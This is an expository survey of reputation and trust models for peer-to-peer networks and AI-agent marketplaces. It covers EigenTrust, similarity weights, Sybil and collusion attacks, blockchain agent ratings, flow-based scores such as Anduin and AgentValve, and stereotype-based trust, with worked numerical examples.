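These conditions favoured similarity weights. With 100 dealings each among only 128 peers, any two peers would have about 37 partners in common by chance. In a network of 10,000 peers, two peers with 100 random partners each would share about one. A single shared partner is very weak evidence of whether a witness is honest, and if there are no shared partners, the similarity is undefined.

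### Passing trust through a network

A truster that shares few partners with a witness may still know someone who knows the witness. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file sharing, follows such chains through the whole network. Each peer $i$ subtracts its bad downloads from peer $j$ from its good ones to get $s_{ij}$. It then sets negative values to zero and divides by the total:

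$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(s_{ik},0)}$$

Each peer thus has one unit of trust to share out, so a malicious peer cannot gain influence by reporting enormous scores. If peer $i$ asks the peers it trusts about peer $k$, it weights each answer by its trust in the peer that gives it:

$$t_{ik}=\sum_j c_{ij}\,c_{jk}$$

If a peer gives 0.9 of its trust to A and 0.1 to B, and A gives C half of its trust while B gives C all of it, the peer's trust in C is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The peer can then ask its friends' friends, and so on. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same list of trust values. This list is the principal eigenvector of the matrix of all the $c_{ij}$, which gives the algorithm its name.

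A group of peers that trust only each other would trap the trust that reaches them. EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share $a$ of all trust to a few *pre-trusted peers* in each round. These might be the network's designers or first users. If $\mathbf p$ is the vector that divides one unit of trust among them, and $C$ is the matrix of the $c_{ij}$, each round computes

$$\mathbf t\leftarrow(1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T}\mathbf t+a\,\mathbf p$$

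In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds. A peer that trusts nobody else gives all its trust to the pre-trusted peers. Which peers are pre-trusted matters a great deal, and Kamvar and colleagues leave open how best to choose them.

The resulting values are shares of the network's trust, not probabilities of success. In a network of 1,000 equally good peers, each has a value of about 0.001, whether they are all excellent or all mediocre. Because $s_{ij}$ subtracts bad downloads from good ones, a peer with 100 good downloads and 90 bad ones gets the same $s_{ij}$ as one with ten good and none bad. Setting negative values to zero also gives a peer that has sent fifty bad files the same value as a stranger.

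Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a 2003 simulation with 63 good peers, including three pre-trusted ones, and a varying number of malicious peers. The malicious peers sent only fake files, gave all their trust to each other, and connected to the busiest parts of the network. When malicious peers made up 40% of all peers, about 87% of downloads were fake if users chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Around half of the remaining fakes would have occurred even without malicious peers, because good peers sent a fake file by mistake 5% of the time.

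The malicious peers did better by sending some real files. In a network with 53 good and 20 malicious peers, the share of fake downloads peaked at 28%, when the malicious peers sent real files half the time. Like Xiong and Liu's simpler weight, EigenTrust assumes that a peer that sends good files also gives honest opinions. A peer that sends only real files can therefore pass its trust on to one that sends fakes.

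When users in these simulations always chose the most trusted peer, that peer came to handle nearly every request it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had users choose peers with probability proportional to their trust values, with a 10% chance of trying a peer whose value was zero, so that newcomers could earn trust.

### One score for everyone or one for each truster

EigenTrust produces a *global* score, which is the same for every truster. PeerTrust's similarity weights make its score *personal*, so two trusters can reach different conclusions about a peer from the same ratings.

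A global score uses everyone's evidence, and a newcomer can consult it right away, but it ignores differences between trusters. If half of a restaurant's customers love spicy food and the other half can't eat it, the average rating describes nobody's experience. A global score also hides whether a peer treats large and small customers differently, and whoever controls most of the ratings controls the score. Xiong and Liu's experiment showed how complete that control can be when the majority is malicious.

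A personal score keeps these differences but uses less of the evidence, because it depends on witnesses whose ratings the truster can compare with its own. A newcomer has no ratings to compare, so personal scores don't work for it when it needs them. It is also the least able to tell a witness with unusual tastes from a liar.

Computation is less of an obstacle than one might expect. In PeerTrust's network without a central server, the similarity method required contacting each peer that had rated the target, which added nearly 100 lookups in the simulation. An exact calculation with trust values as weights required data about every peer in the network, so the work grew with the network's size. Both methods took much less work when peers stored earlier results.

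A combination of the two kinds of score is the obvious answer. Kamvar and colleagues suggest

$$\mathbf t_{\text{personal}}=d\,\mathbf t+(1-d)\,\mathbf c_i$$

with $d$ between 0 and 1, so that a peer can avoid a source that has served it badly but serves others well. The formula does this only in part. Because bad experience and no experience both give $c_{ij}=0$, a source that has cheated the truster ranks level with an untried source that has the same global score. Combining success and failure counts instead would let the cheating count against it.

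The balance between private and public knowledge of a witness should also change over time. Zhang and Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Trust Modeling in Multiagent Electronic Marketplaces with Buying Advisors*, judge witnesses by both and adjust the weights as they go. A truster might start with the public score and rely more on its own comparisons as it gains partners in common with the witnesses.

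### What a report should contain

A witness could send a single score, its counts of successes and failures, or the full record of what the peer promised and delivered each time. The single score is the least useful, because a score of 0.6 could come from five dealings or five hundred. Counts show how many dealings there were, and a truster that believes them can add them directly to its own.

Counts that nobody checks are easy to inflate. Teacy, Luck and colleagues describe a provider that adds a million invented successes to a hundred real reports, which raises its estimated success rate above 0.9999. TRAVOS's adjustment limits such claims, and so does a platform that has a record of how many dealings took place.

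If a witness shares its full record of past jobs, the truster can weight each job by similarity and judge it by its own standards, for example by counting a delivery that was two days late as a failure even if the witness was happy with it. The truster can do neither with a score or a pair of counts, because these don't describe the individual jobs. In POYRAZ, a model that Teacy, Luck and colleagues review, witnesses describe each dealing in a shared ontology, and each truster then decides how it would have rated that dealing. This removes much of the need to learn what a witness's ratings mean.

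A witness that shares its full record loses privacy, because the record shows what it buys, from whom, how often and possibly at what price. A company may not want a competitor to know this. Teacy, Luck and colleagues doubt that witnesses will always volunteer so much. A detailed record may still be false. In PeerTrust, each witness digitally signs its feedback so that nobody else can alter it, but a signature doesn't prove that the dealing took place or went as described.

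Details also help to prevent *double counting*. Suppose Dave has had four good dealings with a seller and tells both Bob and Carol, who each pass this on to Alice as their own opinion. Alice counts eight successes instead of four, so her trust rises to 0.90 instead of 0.83 and her uncertainty falls to 0.20 instead of 0.33. With five such intermediaries, she would count the same four dealings as 20 successes, and her trust would rise to 0.955. Wang and colleagues add up evidence only when it reaches the truster by routes that do not overlap. To apply this rule, Alice has to know that Bob and Carol both got their information from Dave, which she could not learn from two bare scores.

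PeerTrust stores each rating with the identities of the rater and the rated peer, the time or number of the transaction, and any relevant context, which is enough to detect duplicates. A witness that wants more privacy could leave out prices and exact goods, and report separate counts for each broad kind of task with a random identifier for each transaction. The truster could then count each transaction once and weight it by context, though it would have to accept the witness's judgement of what counts as a success.

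## Collusion and false identities

A truster can use transaction identifiers to avoid counting one dealing twice, but they don't help if the dealing never happened or if several witnesses have agreed on what to say. The tests of TRAVOS and PeerTrust also used fairly unsophisticated liars, who lied about everyone from the start, so a truster could learn to ignore them.

Colluders can praise a partner, blame a rival, praise each other in a ring, or trade with each other so that the praise looks earned. Under the beta formula, a seller with 2 successes and 8 failures has a trust score of 0.25, and 20 invented successes raise it to 0.72. A rival with 8 successes and 2 failures falls from 0.75 to 0.28 after 20 invented failures. If ten colluders with no earlier ratings each praise the other nine once, every member of the ring reaches 0.91.

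A platform can make this harder by accepting ratings only from paying customers. The ring then has to fake sales by having its members buy from each other. The money stays within the ring, so they lose only the transaction fees. At 2 cents per payment, the 90 sales behind the ring's 90 ratings cost $1.80.

Human colluders have to share the proceeds, and any of them may reveal the scheme. In a Sybil attack, one party can do all of the above without partners by running many false identities. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that in a network that scores agents by work done minus work received, an attacker can raise its score just by creating identities that report having received work from it. The paper calls a Sybil attack *passive* if only one of the attacker's identities has links to honest agents, and *active* if several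 do.

### Agent ratings on three blockchains

The clearest recent evidence comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and provides one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback about them, and one for independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the first two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, and found no working deployment of the third. By then, the first two held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records.

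Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and its authorised operators, but an owner can get round this rule by opening another account. Reviewers can attach evidence of a payment or a task, but between 98.7% and 100% of the records on each blockchain have neither.

Xiong and colleagues looked for false identities by tracing each reviewer's first coins back from sender to sender. A new account needs coins to pay its first transaction fee, so somebody usually has to send it some. The researchers grouped reviewers whose coins led back to the same account, and joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded both. They left out coins that came from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) because such contracts often serve many unrelated users.

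| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating, in cents | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

A shared source of money doesn't prove collusion, because customers of one exchange may all receive their first coins from the same account. The percentages also represent very different numbers of reviewers. BNB Smart Chain had only 76, so 59.2% is 45 accounts.

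The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence, because innocent customers would be unlikely to act this way. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all feedback there. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions.

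However, much of the flagged feedback was not praise. The 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 in 73% of their records. Among agents there that also had other feedback, the flagged records lowered the average score by a median of 9 points. On Ethereum, they raised it by 11 points, and by 16 points for agents that listed a service and so were most likely to attract buyers. Some of the feedback may therefore be automated filler. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether anyone lost money by relying on it.

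Changing a score costs so little because most agents have few ratings and the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has $n$ ratings that average $m$, the number of perfect scores needed to raise the average to $\tau$ is

$$k=n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau}$$

rounded up. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one perfect score to reach 90. An agent with 300 ratings that average 85 would need 150, which would cost 41 cents on Base.

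The registry also accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of −155,000 would lower that average to about zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this, but it would not help on a blockchain where false identities write most of the feedback.

Requiring evidence of payment would help only if someone checked it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records that claimed a payment, the same share as for records without evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry accept a rating only if it refers to a real payment or a confirmed task. This would block ratings of invented dealings, but members of a ring could still pay each other.

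### Copying the truster's ratings

PeerTrust's similarity weights help only against liars whose other ratings differ from the truster's. If the truster's ratings are public, an attacker can create a false identity, copy those ratings, and then add a dishonest rating.

| Peer rated | Truster | Honest witness | False identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
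| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The attacker | none | 0.1 | 1.0 |

PeerTrust's formula gives the honest witness a similarity of 0.84 and the false identity a similarity of 1. With only the honest witness, the attacker's trust would be 0.10. The false identity raises it to 0.59, and ten such identities raise it to 0.93. The false identity has more influence than the honest witness because it copies ratings, while two honest people rarely agree on everything.

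Treating perfect agreement as suspicious would not help much, because the attacker could change each copied rating by 0.05 and still have a similarity of 0.95, which is higher than the honest witness's.

A better defence is to collect witnesses' reports before the truster's own results are known, as TRAVOS does when it measures accuracy. The attacker then has to predict the results, which is easy for sellers that everyone knows to be reliable. If a false identity gives glowing reports on such sellers, and the truster then has five good dealings with them, TRAVOS calculates an accuracy of 0.74 for the identity's next glowing report, compared with 0.2 for an unknown witness.

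The truster could also keep its ratings secret, but then nobody else could learn from them. If every rating needs a real purchase, the attacker has to buy something from each of the five peers, and it will choose the cheapest item each one sells.

### Copying the whole network

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that a large class of reputation scores cannot withstand false identities. They consider functions that use a network of links between peers to give each peer a score. A link might represent a rating or the amount of work one peer has done for another.

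A reputation function is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on who the peers are. If two peers swap names, they swap scores, and nothing else changes. Average ratings and customer counts are both symmetric.

There are two standards for resisting false identities. A function is *value-sybilproof* if an attacker that creates false identities can never give any of its identities a higher score than the attacker had before. It is *rank-sybilproof* if none of those identities can catch up with a peer that used to rank above the attacker. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof, except trivial ones that give everybody the same score.

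A copying argument shows why rank-sybilproofness is impossible. Suppose a network has six peers, with Hana ranked first and the attacker last. The attacker creates six false identities, one double for each peer, and links them to each other exactly as the original peers are linked. Swapping every peer with its double leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric function has to give each double the same score as its original. Hana's double, which belongs to the attacker, therefore ties with Hana for first place. The attacker achieves this without doing any work for anyone, because all the new links are between its own identities.

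EigenTrust is not symmetric, because it favours its pre-trusted peers over their doubles, but an asymmetric function can still be easy to manipulate. Stannat and colleagues describe an attack on personalised PageRank, which spreads trust through a network much as EigenTrust does. The attacker creates one false identity and adds very strong links in both directions between it and their own identity, so that trust circulates between the two.

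If 15% of all trust returns to the truster in each round, and the attacker previously passed its trust on to others and got none of it back, the loop multiplies the attacker's score by $1/(1-0.85^2)$, or about 3.6.

### Trust as a flow from the truster

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which scores based on paths and flows are sybilproof. The best-known example is *maximum flow*. Each link's capacity is the amount of trust one peer extends to another. A peer's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the truster without exceeding any link's capacity.

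Here is a small network in which M is the attacker:

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Truster to A | 5 |
| Truster to B | 4 |
| A to H | 2 |
| B to H | 4 |
| A to M | 3 |

H can receive 2 through A and 4 through B, so its score is 6. M's score is 3. Suppose M creates a thousand false identities and connects them to itself and each other with links of capacity 1,000. Every path from the truster to any of them still passes through the link from A to M, so none of them can score more than 3, and M's own score stays at 3. To raise its score, M has to persuade A to extend more trust or get a link from another honest peer.

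The copying argument fails here because the score depends on where the flow starts. M can make an exact copy of the whole network, including the truster, but the real truster has no link to the copy, so every peer in it has a score of zero.

Walsh and Sirer, in *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing*, used a flow-based trust calculation in a public file-sharing network. Their program, Credence, ran on top of Gnutella and let users check whether a file was authentic using endorsements from other users, including ones they had never dealt with. People downloaded it more than 10,000 times, which shows that the approach was practical but not how well it resisted attack.

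Maximum flow, however, limits the score of each false identity but not the sum of their scores. If M's thousand identities each have a score of 3, and the truster will risk 3 dollars on any peer with that score, the truster can lose 3,000 dollars through a link with a capacity of 3.

Stannat and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which compares the total gained by all of an attacker's identities with what the attacker has contributed to honest agents. An attack is *strongly beneficial* if the attacker gains without contributing anything, or if the ratio of gain to contribution grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. Maximum flow is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof, but it still allows strongly beneficial attacks.

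Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that such attacks are unavoidable under three reasonable-looking conditions, even when each agent calculates its own scores. One condition was that a peer must get a positive score if a chain of sufficiently large contributions connects it to the truster. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof wrongly counted the attacker's contribution as zero, although the attacker had already done some work for an honest agent. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. The three conditions alone therefore don't rule out a secure score, but Stannat and colleagues also proved new impossibility results under stronger conditions.

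### Ratings from 66 million payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied flow to real payments between software agents. Their data come from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request. Between March and August 2026, they recorded 66.1 million payments across 16 blockchains, totaling 6.1 million dollars, with a median of one cent.

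Anduin needs no ratings because it treats each payment as a link. To assess an unfamiliar seller for a buyer, it traces routes from the buyer to a seller the buyer already pays, then to another customer of that seller, and then to the unfamiliar seller. The capacity of each link is the amount paid over the past 90 days.

Ramji and colleagues tested three versions of the score. Suppose a buyer has spent 4 dollars at a known seller. One other customer has spent 8 dollars there and 8 at the new seller, and a second has spent 1 dollar at each.

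- The *maximum-flow* score is 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own 4 dollars.
- The *summed* score treats each customer separately and adds the results. The first customer contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, for a score of 5.
- The *amplified* score multiplies the buyer's 4 dollars by the number of customers who use both sellers. This gives a capacity of 8, and the score is 8.

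Under certain assumptions, an attacker that spends $m$ dollars at the buyer's known sellers cannot get a score above $m$ in any of the three versions. False customers can pay the attacker's own shop any amount, since the attacker gets the money back. But they also need links to the buyer's known sellers, and the attacker cannot recover money paid to honest sellers.

Ramji and colleagues compared the rules on 813 buyers who, in the 30 days after a cut-off date, paid an established seller they had never used. They checked how often each rule ranked that seller first. They then calculated the lowest cost for an attacker to get its own seller to the top of all 813 buyers' lists, or into the top 25. The *similarity rule* in the table counts how many of a new seller's customers share at least one known seller with the buyer.

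| Rule | Correct seller ranked first | Cost of first place, in dollars | Cost of top 25, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | 217,539 | 310 |
| Similarity rule | 23.2% | 358 | 50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | 4,673 | 898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | 4,330 | 494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | 8,259 | 554 |

The similarity rule is cheap to manipulate for the same reason that PeerTrust's weights are. A false customer makes one tiny purchase from a seller the buyer uses, and then "buys" from the attacker. Amplified flow predicts the buyer's next seller about as well as the similarity rule does, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Plain maximum flow costs 13 times as much, but it often gives several sellers the same top score, which makes it a poor guide.

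Amplified flow has a smaller advantage over the similarity rule when the attacker has modest aims. Getting into the top 25 costs 11 times as much under amplified flow as under the similarity rule. The cost also falls if the attacker picks its victims. One buyer accounted for 12,612 of the 41,331 dollars that the 813 buyers spent. Reaching the top of that buyer's list costs 291 dollars under amplified flow, or 2.3% of what the buyer spends in 90 days. This is far more than the 1.86 dollars needed under the similarity rule, but would still be a good investment for a fraud.

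The limit on the attacker's score also assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. An attacker can break this assumption by selling the buyer something honestly. Suppose the buyer has spent 1 dollar at the attacker's honest shop. The attacker creates 100 false customers, and each pays 1 dollar to that shop and 1 dollar to a second, fraudulent shop. The attacker gets all the money back except 200 transaction fees, which total 3.40 dollars at the average fee of 1.7 cents. Under maximum flow, these customers can add at most 1 to the fraudulent shop's score. Under summed or amplified flow, the two versions that predict purchases well, they add 100, so a single honest sale is enough for an attacker to defeat either version.

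Prediction also doesn't quite meet a truster's needs, because Ramji and colleagues measured whether a buyer went on to pay a seller, not whether the seller did good work. A payment counts in the seller's favour even if the customer was disappointed, so a popular but mediocre seller would score well.

### Limiting the total loss

A network can limit how much honest agents stand to lose instead of trying to get every score right, as in *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Its smart contract approves a payment only if the trust network has enough free capacity between the buyer and the seller. The contract then reserves that capacity on every link along the route until the buyer reports the result.

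In the small network above, the truster could pay 3 dollars to one of M's false identities, which would reserve the whole link from A to M. The contract would then reject a payment to a second false identity. Even a thousand identities can together put at most 3 dollars at risk at any one time, a combined limit that maximum flow alone does not impose.

The buyer's report decides what happens to the reserved capacity:

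- After a positive report, the capacity becomes free again, and the buyer gets a new direct link to the seller with a capacity equal to the payment.
- After a neutral report, or none before the deadline, the capacity becomes free again and nothing else changes.
- After a negative report, the capacity is lost for good.

Under AgentValve, the amount at risk can never exceed the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 10,000 false identities. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simple rules that added up everyone's feedback, but did not grow under AgentValve. This result follows directly from AgentValve's design, so the simulations mainly show that the program works as intended.

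Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. If M delivers honestly once, the truster's positive report creates a new link of capacity 3, and M can then steal 6 dollars instead of 3. If the truster doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract treats the truster's silence as a neutral report and frees the capacity, so M can steal the same amount again. A longer deadline would help, but it would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

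A malicious buyer could also use false negative reports to cut honest sellers off from their customers, because a negative report destroys capacity on every link of the route, including links between honest agents. To limit this, AgentValve only gives a buyer a link into the honest part of the network if the buyer pays an honest seller and reports a good result, or makes a first purchase through one of a few accounts that the designers trust. The contract also limits the length of routes. If the limit is six links, each dollar that the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most 5 dollars of capacity between them.

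### The cost to honest newcomers and small traders

All of these defences make it harder to gain trust without a history, including for honest newcomers. Xiong and colleagues propose limiting the combined influence of accounts with a common funder. That would weaken a fraud with 80 accounts, but it would also affect unrelated people who got their first coins from the same source. They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating, but a large firm can spare the money more easily than a hobbyist with one small agent.

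Under Anduin, a buyer that has never paid anyone gets no ratings. This is a minor problem, since one purchase is enough to start. New sellers are worse off, because they have no rating until they find a customer who also uses one of the buyer's known sellers. The test left out sellers with fewer than two customers, so it does not show how well Anduin would work for them. Even with those sellers left out, 9.3% of the buyers chose a seller that Anduin could not reach.

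Using dollar amounts as capacities puts small traders at a disadvantage. Ten customers who have each paid a seller one cent can add at most ten cents to its score, however satisfied they are. Counting payments instead of dollars would treat small sellers more fairly, and it made the predictions slightly better. But an attacker could then raise its score with the smallest possible payments, each costing little more than the transaction fee.

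In AgentValve, a new seller gets its first incoming link by paying the system a non-refundable fee, and it receives the same amount of capacity from one of the trusted accounts. To accept a first order of 50 dollars, a seller must therefore pay 50 dollars. This removes the profit from joining, stealing once and leaving, but the fee is high for an honest seller with a small margin. New buyers don't pay it, because they can make their first purchase through a trusted account.

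Approving a payment costs between 4 and 21 cents in the simplest case. That is acceptable for a $50 order, but the median x402 payment is one cent.

The system also turns away honest customers. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried to send payments of up to about 12 dollars between them. In 44% of cases, the network lacked the capacity for the payment by any route. The system approved half of the payments when each could use up to eight routes of up to ten links, and 41% when each could use up to four routes of up to six links. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, it approved every payment under the looser limits, so refusals should become rarer as more agents in a market have dealt with each other before.

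## Judging an unknown peer by the peers it resembles

Before anyone has dealt with a new peer, a truster can see features such as the company that runs it, its role, its certificates and the service it offers. If the truster has dealt with other peers that share these features, the outcomes of those dealings are evidence about the new one. Neither Anduin nor AgentValve uses these features. Anduin cannot rate a new seller until the seller has the right customers, and AgentValve makes a new seller pay for its first link.

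Similarity weights let a truster use a seller's beer sales as evidence about its wine sales. A truster can also use one seller's wine sales as evidence about another seller's. This evidence naturally belongs in the base rate $a$, the trust that a peer gets before it has a record. Most of the examples so far set $a$ to 0.5 for every peer, but a truster can learn a different base rate for each kind of peer.

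### Learning a base rate from known peers

Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed judging an unknown peer by the peers it resembles in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes* (2010). As Teacy, Luck and colleagues describe the method, the truster lists every peer it has dealt with, along with each peer's features and its current trust in that peer. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that predicts trust from the features. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) identifies the algorithm as M5, which builds a *model tree*. The tree resembles the decision trees that Urbano and colleagues built for each supplier, but it covers many peers and predicts a number instead of success or failure.

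Here is an invented list of six carriers:

| Carrier | Certified | Company | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | North | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | North | 0.7 |
| C | Yes | South | 0.8 |
| D | No | North | 0.4 |
| E | No | South | 0.3 |
| F | No | South | 0.2 |

M5 chooses the feature to split on by information gain, but with the standard deviation of the trust values in place of entropy. The whole list has a standard deviation of 0.26. Splitting by certificate reduces this by 0.18, and splitting by company reduces it by only 0.03, so the tree asks about the certificate first. A new certified carrier gets a base rate of 0.8 and a new uncertified one gets 0.3. (M5 can also fit a small linear equation at the end of each branch, so that the company could still shift these values a little.)

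The base rate then enters the beta formula as usual, and direct evidence gradually replaces it.

| Carrier's own record | Trust if uncertified | Trust if certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 success | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.72 | 0.80 |

After $n$ outcomes, the gap between the two columns is $2/(n+2)$ of its original 0.5, so ten outcomes remove five sixths of it.

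A truster that has just joined the network has no past interactions to learn from, but it can ask an experienced truster for a prediction about an unknown peer. The experienced truster does not need to have met that peer, as long as it has dealt with similar ones. *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) calls these second-hand predictions stereotypical reputation.

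Teacy and colleagues object that the method assumes trusters share these predictions truthfully, and point out that it ignores how much evidence supports each trust value in the list. Suppose the truster knows two certified carriers. One has succeeded in 90 of 100 jobs, and the other has failed its only job. Their trust values are 0.89 and 0.33. A tree that weights them equally would predict 0.61 for the next certified carrier, although the second value rests on a single outcome.

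### Pooling the outcomes of a group

StereoTrust avoids this problem by pooling outcomes within each group instead of averaging trust values. *Stereotrust* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2009) introduced the model a year before Burnett and colleagues' work. The truster sorts the peers it knows into groups by their features, and a peer can belong to several groups. For each group, the truster adds up its successes and failures with the members and applies the beta formula to the totals. For a stranger, it averages the trust values of the stranger's groups, weighting each by how many dealings it has had with that group.

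Suppose a reader of product reviews has found 45 of 50 reviews by hi-fi enthusiasts helpful, and 3 of 10 by video gamers. The two groups have trust values of 0.88 and 0.33. A stranger who belongs to both gets

$$\tfrac{50}{60}\times 0.88+\tfrac{10}{60}\times 0.33\approx 0.79$$

The hi-fi group has the most influence only because the reader knows it better. If the stranger is reviewing a game, the gamers' record is more relevant, but the formula doesn't weight groups by relevance. To account for relevance, it relies on an earlier step, in which the truster keeps only the features with the highest information gain.

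Pooling has its own weakness. If 90 of a group's 100 outcomes come from one carrier, the group's trust value mostly describes that carrier, and the outcomes reveal little about how carriers differ. Liu and colleagues recommend that a truster share its view of a group only after enough dealings to be confident about it, and suggest calculating the number with a standard statistical bound. One such bound requires 185 dealings to estimate the true rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The bound assumes independent outcomes, though, so 185 dealings with the same member would not be enough.

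Trusters can also rate each other's stereotypes. If a stereotype correctly predicts the outcome of a dealing, its provider gets a success, and otherwise a failure. This penalises providers that report uncertainty accurately. A provider that correctly reports a 60% success rate for a group will still be marked wrong in about 40% of dealings if the truster reads 60% as a prediction of success.

### Reviewers on Epinions

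Liu and colleagues tested StereoTrust on data from Epinions, a website where users reviewed products and rated each other's reviews. The users who had written or rated reviews in a product category formed a group. For 20 trusters and 150 reviewers, the researchers compared each predicted trust value with the average rating of the reviewer's work.

They also tested an extended version for peers that do not behave like the rest of their group. This version splits each group into members that mostly served the truster well and members that mostly did not. The truster then asks witnesses how often the stranger has satisfied them, and gives more weight to the subgroup whose success rate is closer to the stranger's. The extended version therefore works only if some witness has already dealt with the stranger.

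| Method (2011 results) | Mean error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Groups only | 0.101 |
| Witness reports only | 0.129 |
| Good and bad peers, without product groups | 0.125 |
| Groups, each split into good and bad members | 0.051 |

The combination halved the error. But more than 91% of the ratings were "Very Helpful" or "Most Helpful", so trusters had met few bad reviewers. Liu and colleagues concede that the groups alone overestimated trust. The comparison also did not include a truster that gave every reviewer the same high score, which might have had a small error too.

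Oddly, the extended version can also give a stranger with perfect reports less trust than one with worse reports. Suppose the good half of a group succeeds 90% of the time and the bad half 30%, and trust in each half equals its success rate. A stranger whom witnesses rate at 0.5 is twice as close to the bad half, so it gets a trust of 0.5, and the formula returns any other rating between 0.3 and 0.9 unchanged too. But a stranger with perfect reports gets only 0.83, less than one whose reports average 0.9, because the formula gives some weight to the bad half even for a peer that has done better than both halves.

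### From visible signs to hidden skills

All these methods estimate trust directly from features. *Reasoning with Categories for Trusting Strangers* (Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues) adds an intermediate step. It distinguishes *manifesta*, the signs that other agents can see, from *krypta*, the hidden abilities and attitudes that determine how well an agent does a task. A truster uses the signs to put a stranger into categories, infers the stranger's likely abilities from those categories, and compares them with what the task requires.

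In one example, patients choose doctors. A surgeon has a surgical skill of 99 to 100 and a manual skill of 75 to 100. A careful person scores 80 to 100 for caution but 40 to 60 for availability. Treating appendicitis requires, among other things, 99 for surgical skill and 90 each for manual skill, caution and availability. A patient can therefore expect a careful surgeon to have the skill but not the availability. The patient can work this out without any record of careful surgeons treating appendicitis, which a model tree would need.

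The inference depends on knowing what each category implies, which the simulated patients know completely from the start. A third kind of sign, such as a doctor's sex or age, has no known link to ability, and the patients have to learn from results whether it matters. Venanzi and colleagues built such links into the tasks arbitrarily (female doctors do better with chickenpox and male doctors with appendicitis) and say the task requirements do not describe real medicine.

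### Learning how much the members of a group differ

HABIT, the model that Teacy and colleagues published in 2012, learns both how peers behave on average and how much they vary. It has two levels. The lower level has a *confidence model* for each pair of truster and peer, which describes what the truster can expect from the peer and how certain that expectation is. This level can use success and failure, star ratings or continuous quantities such as delivery times. The upper level has a *reputation model*, which describes how all these expectations are related across peers and witnesses.

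In one version, trust in a new peer is a weighted average over all known peers. With outcomes recorded only as success or failure, it comes to

$$\text{trust}=\frac{c_0v_0t_0+\sum_j v_jt_j}{c_0v_0+\sum_j v_j}$$

Here $t_j$ is the beta estimate for known peer $j$, computed after adding the truster's own outcomes with the new peer to $j$'s record. The weight $v_j$ is the probability of the new peer's record, including witness reports, if the new peer behaves like $j$. The terms $t_0$ and $v_0$ are the same quantities for an imaginary peer with no record, and the constant $c_0$ sets how readily the truster allows for the new peer being unlike any it knows. The weights $v_j$ therefore measure similarity between peers using their behaviour rather than distances set by a designer.

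The table shows what this formula gives for a newcomer without any reports, with $c_0=1$.

| Peers the truster already knows | Trust in a newcomer | Trust after its first success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 that each failed ten times | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 20 that each succeeded five times and failed five times | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10 that succeeded ten times each and 10 that failed ten times each | 0.50 | 0.85 |

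Three of these trusters start at 0.50 but learn very different amounts from the first success. One success is probably luck if every known peer is erratic, but if known peers are either excellent or hopeless, it shows almost conclusively which kind the newcomer is. A learned base rate alone cannot capture this difference, because the beta formula always gives the base rate the weight of two imaginary outcomes.

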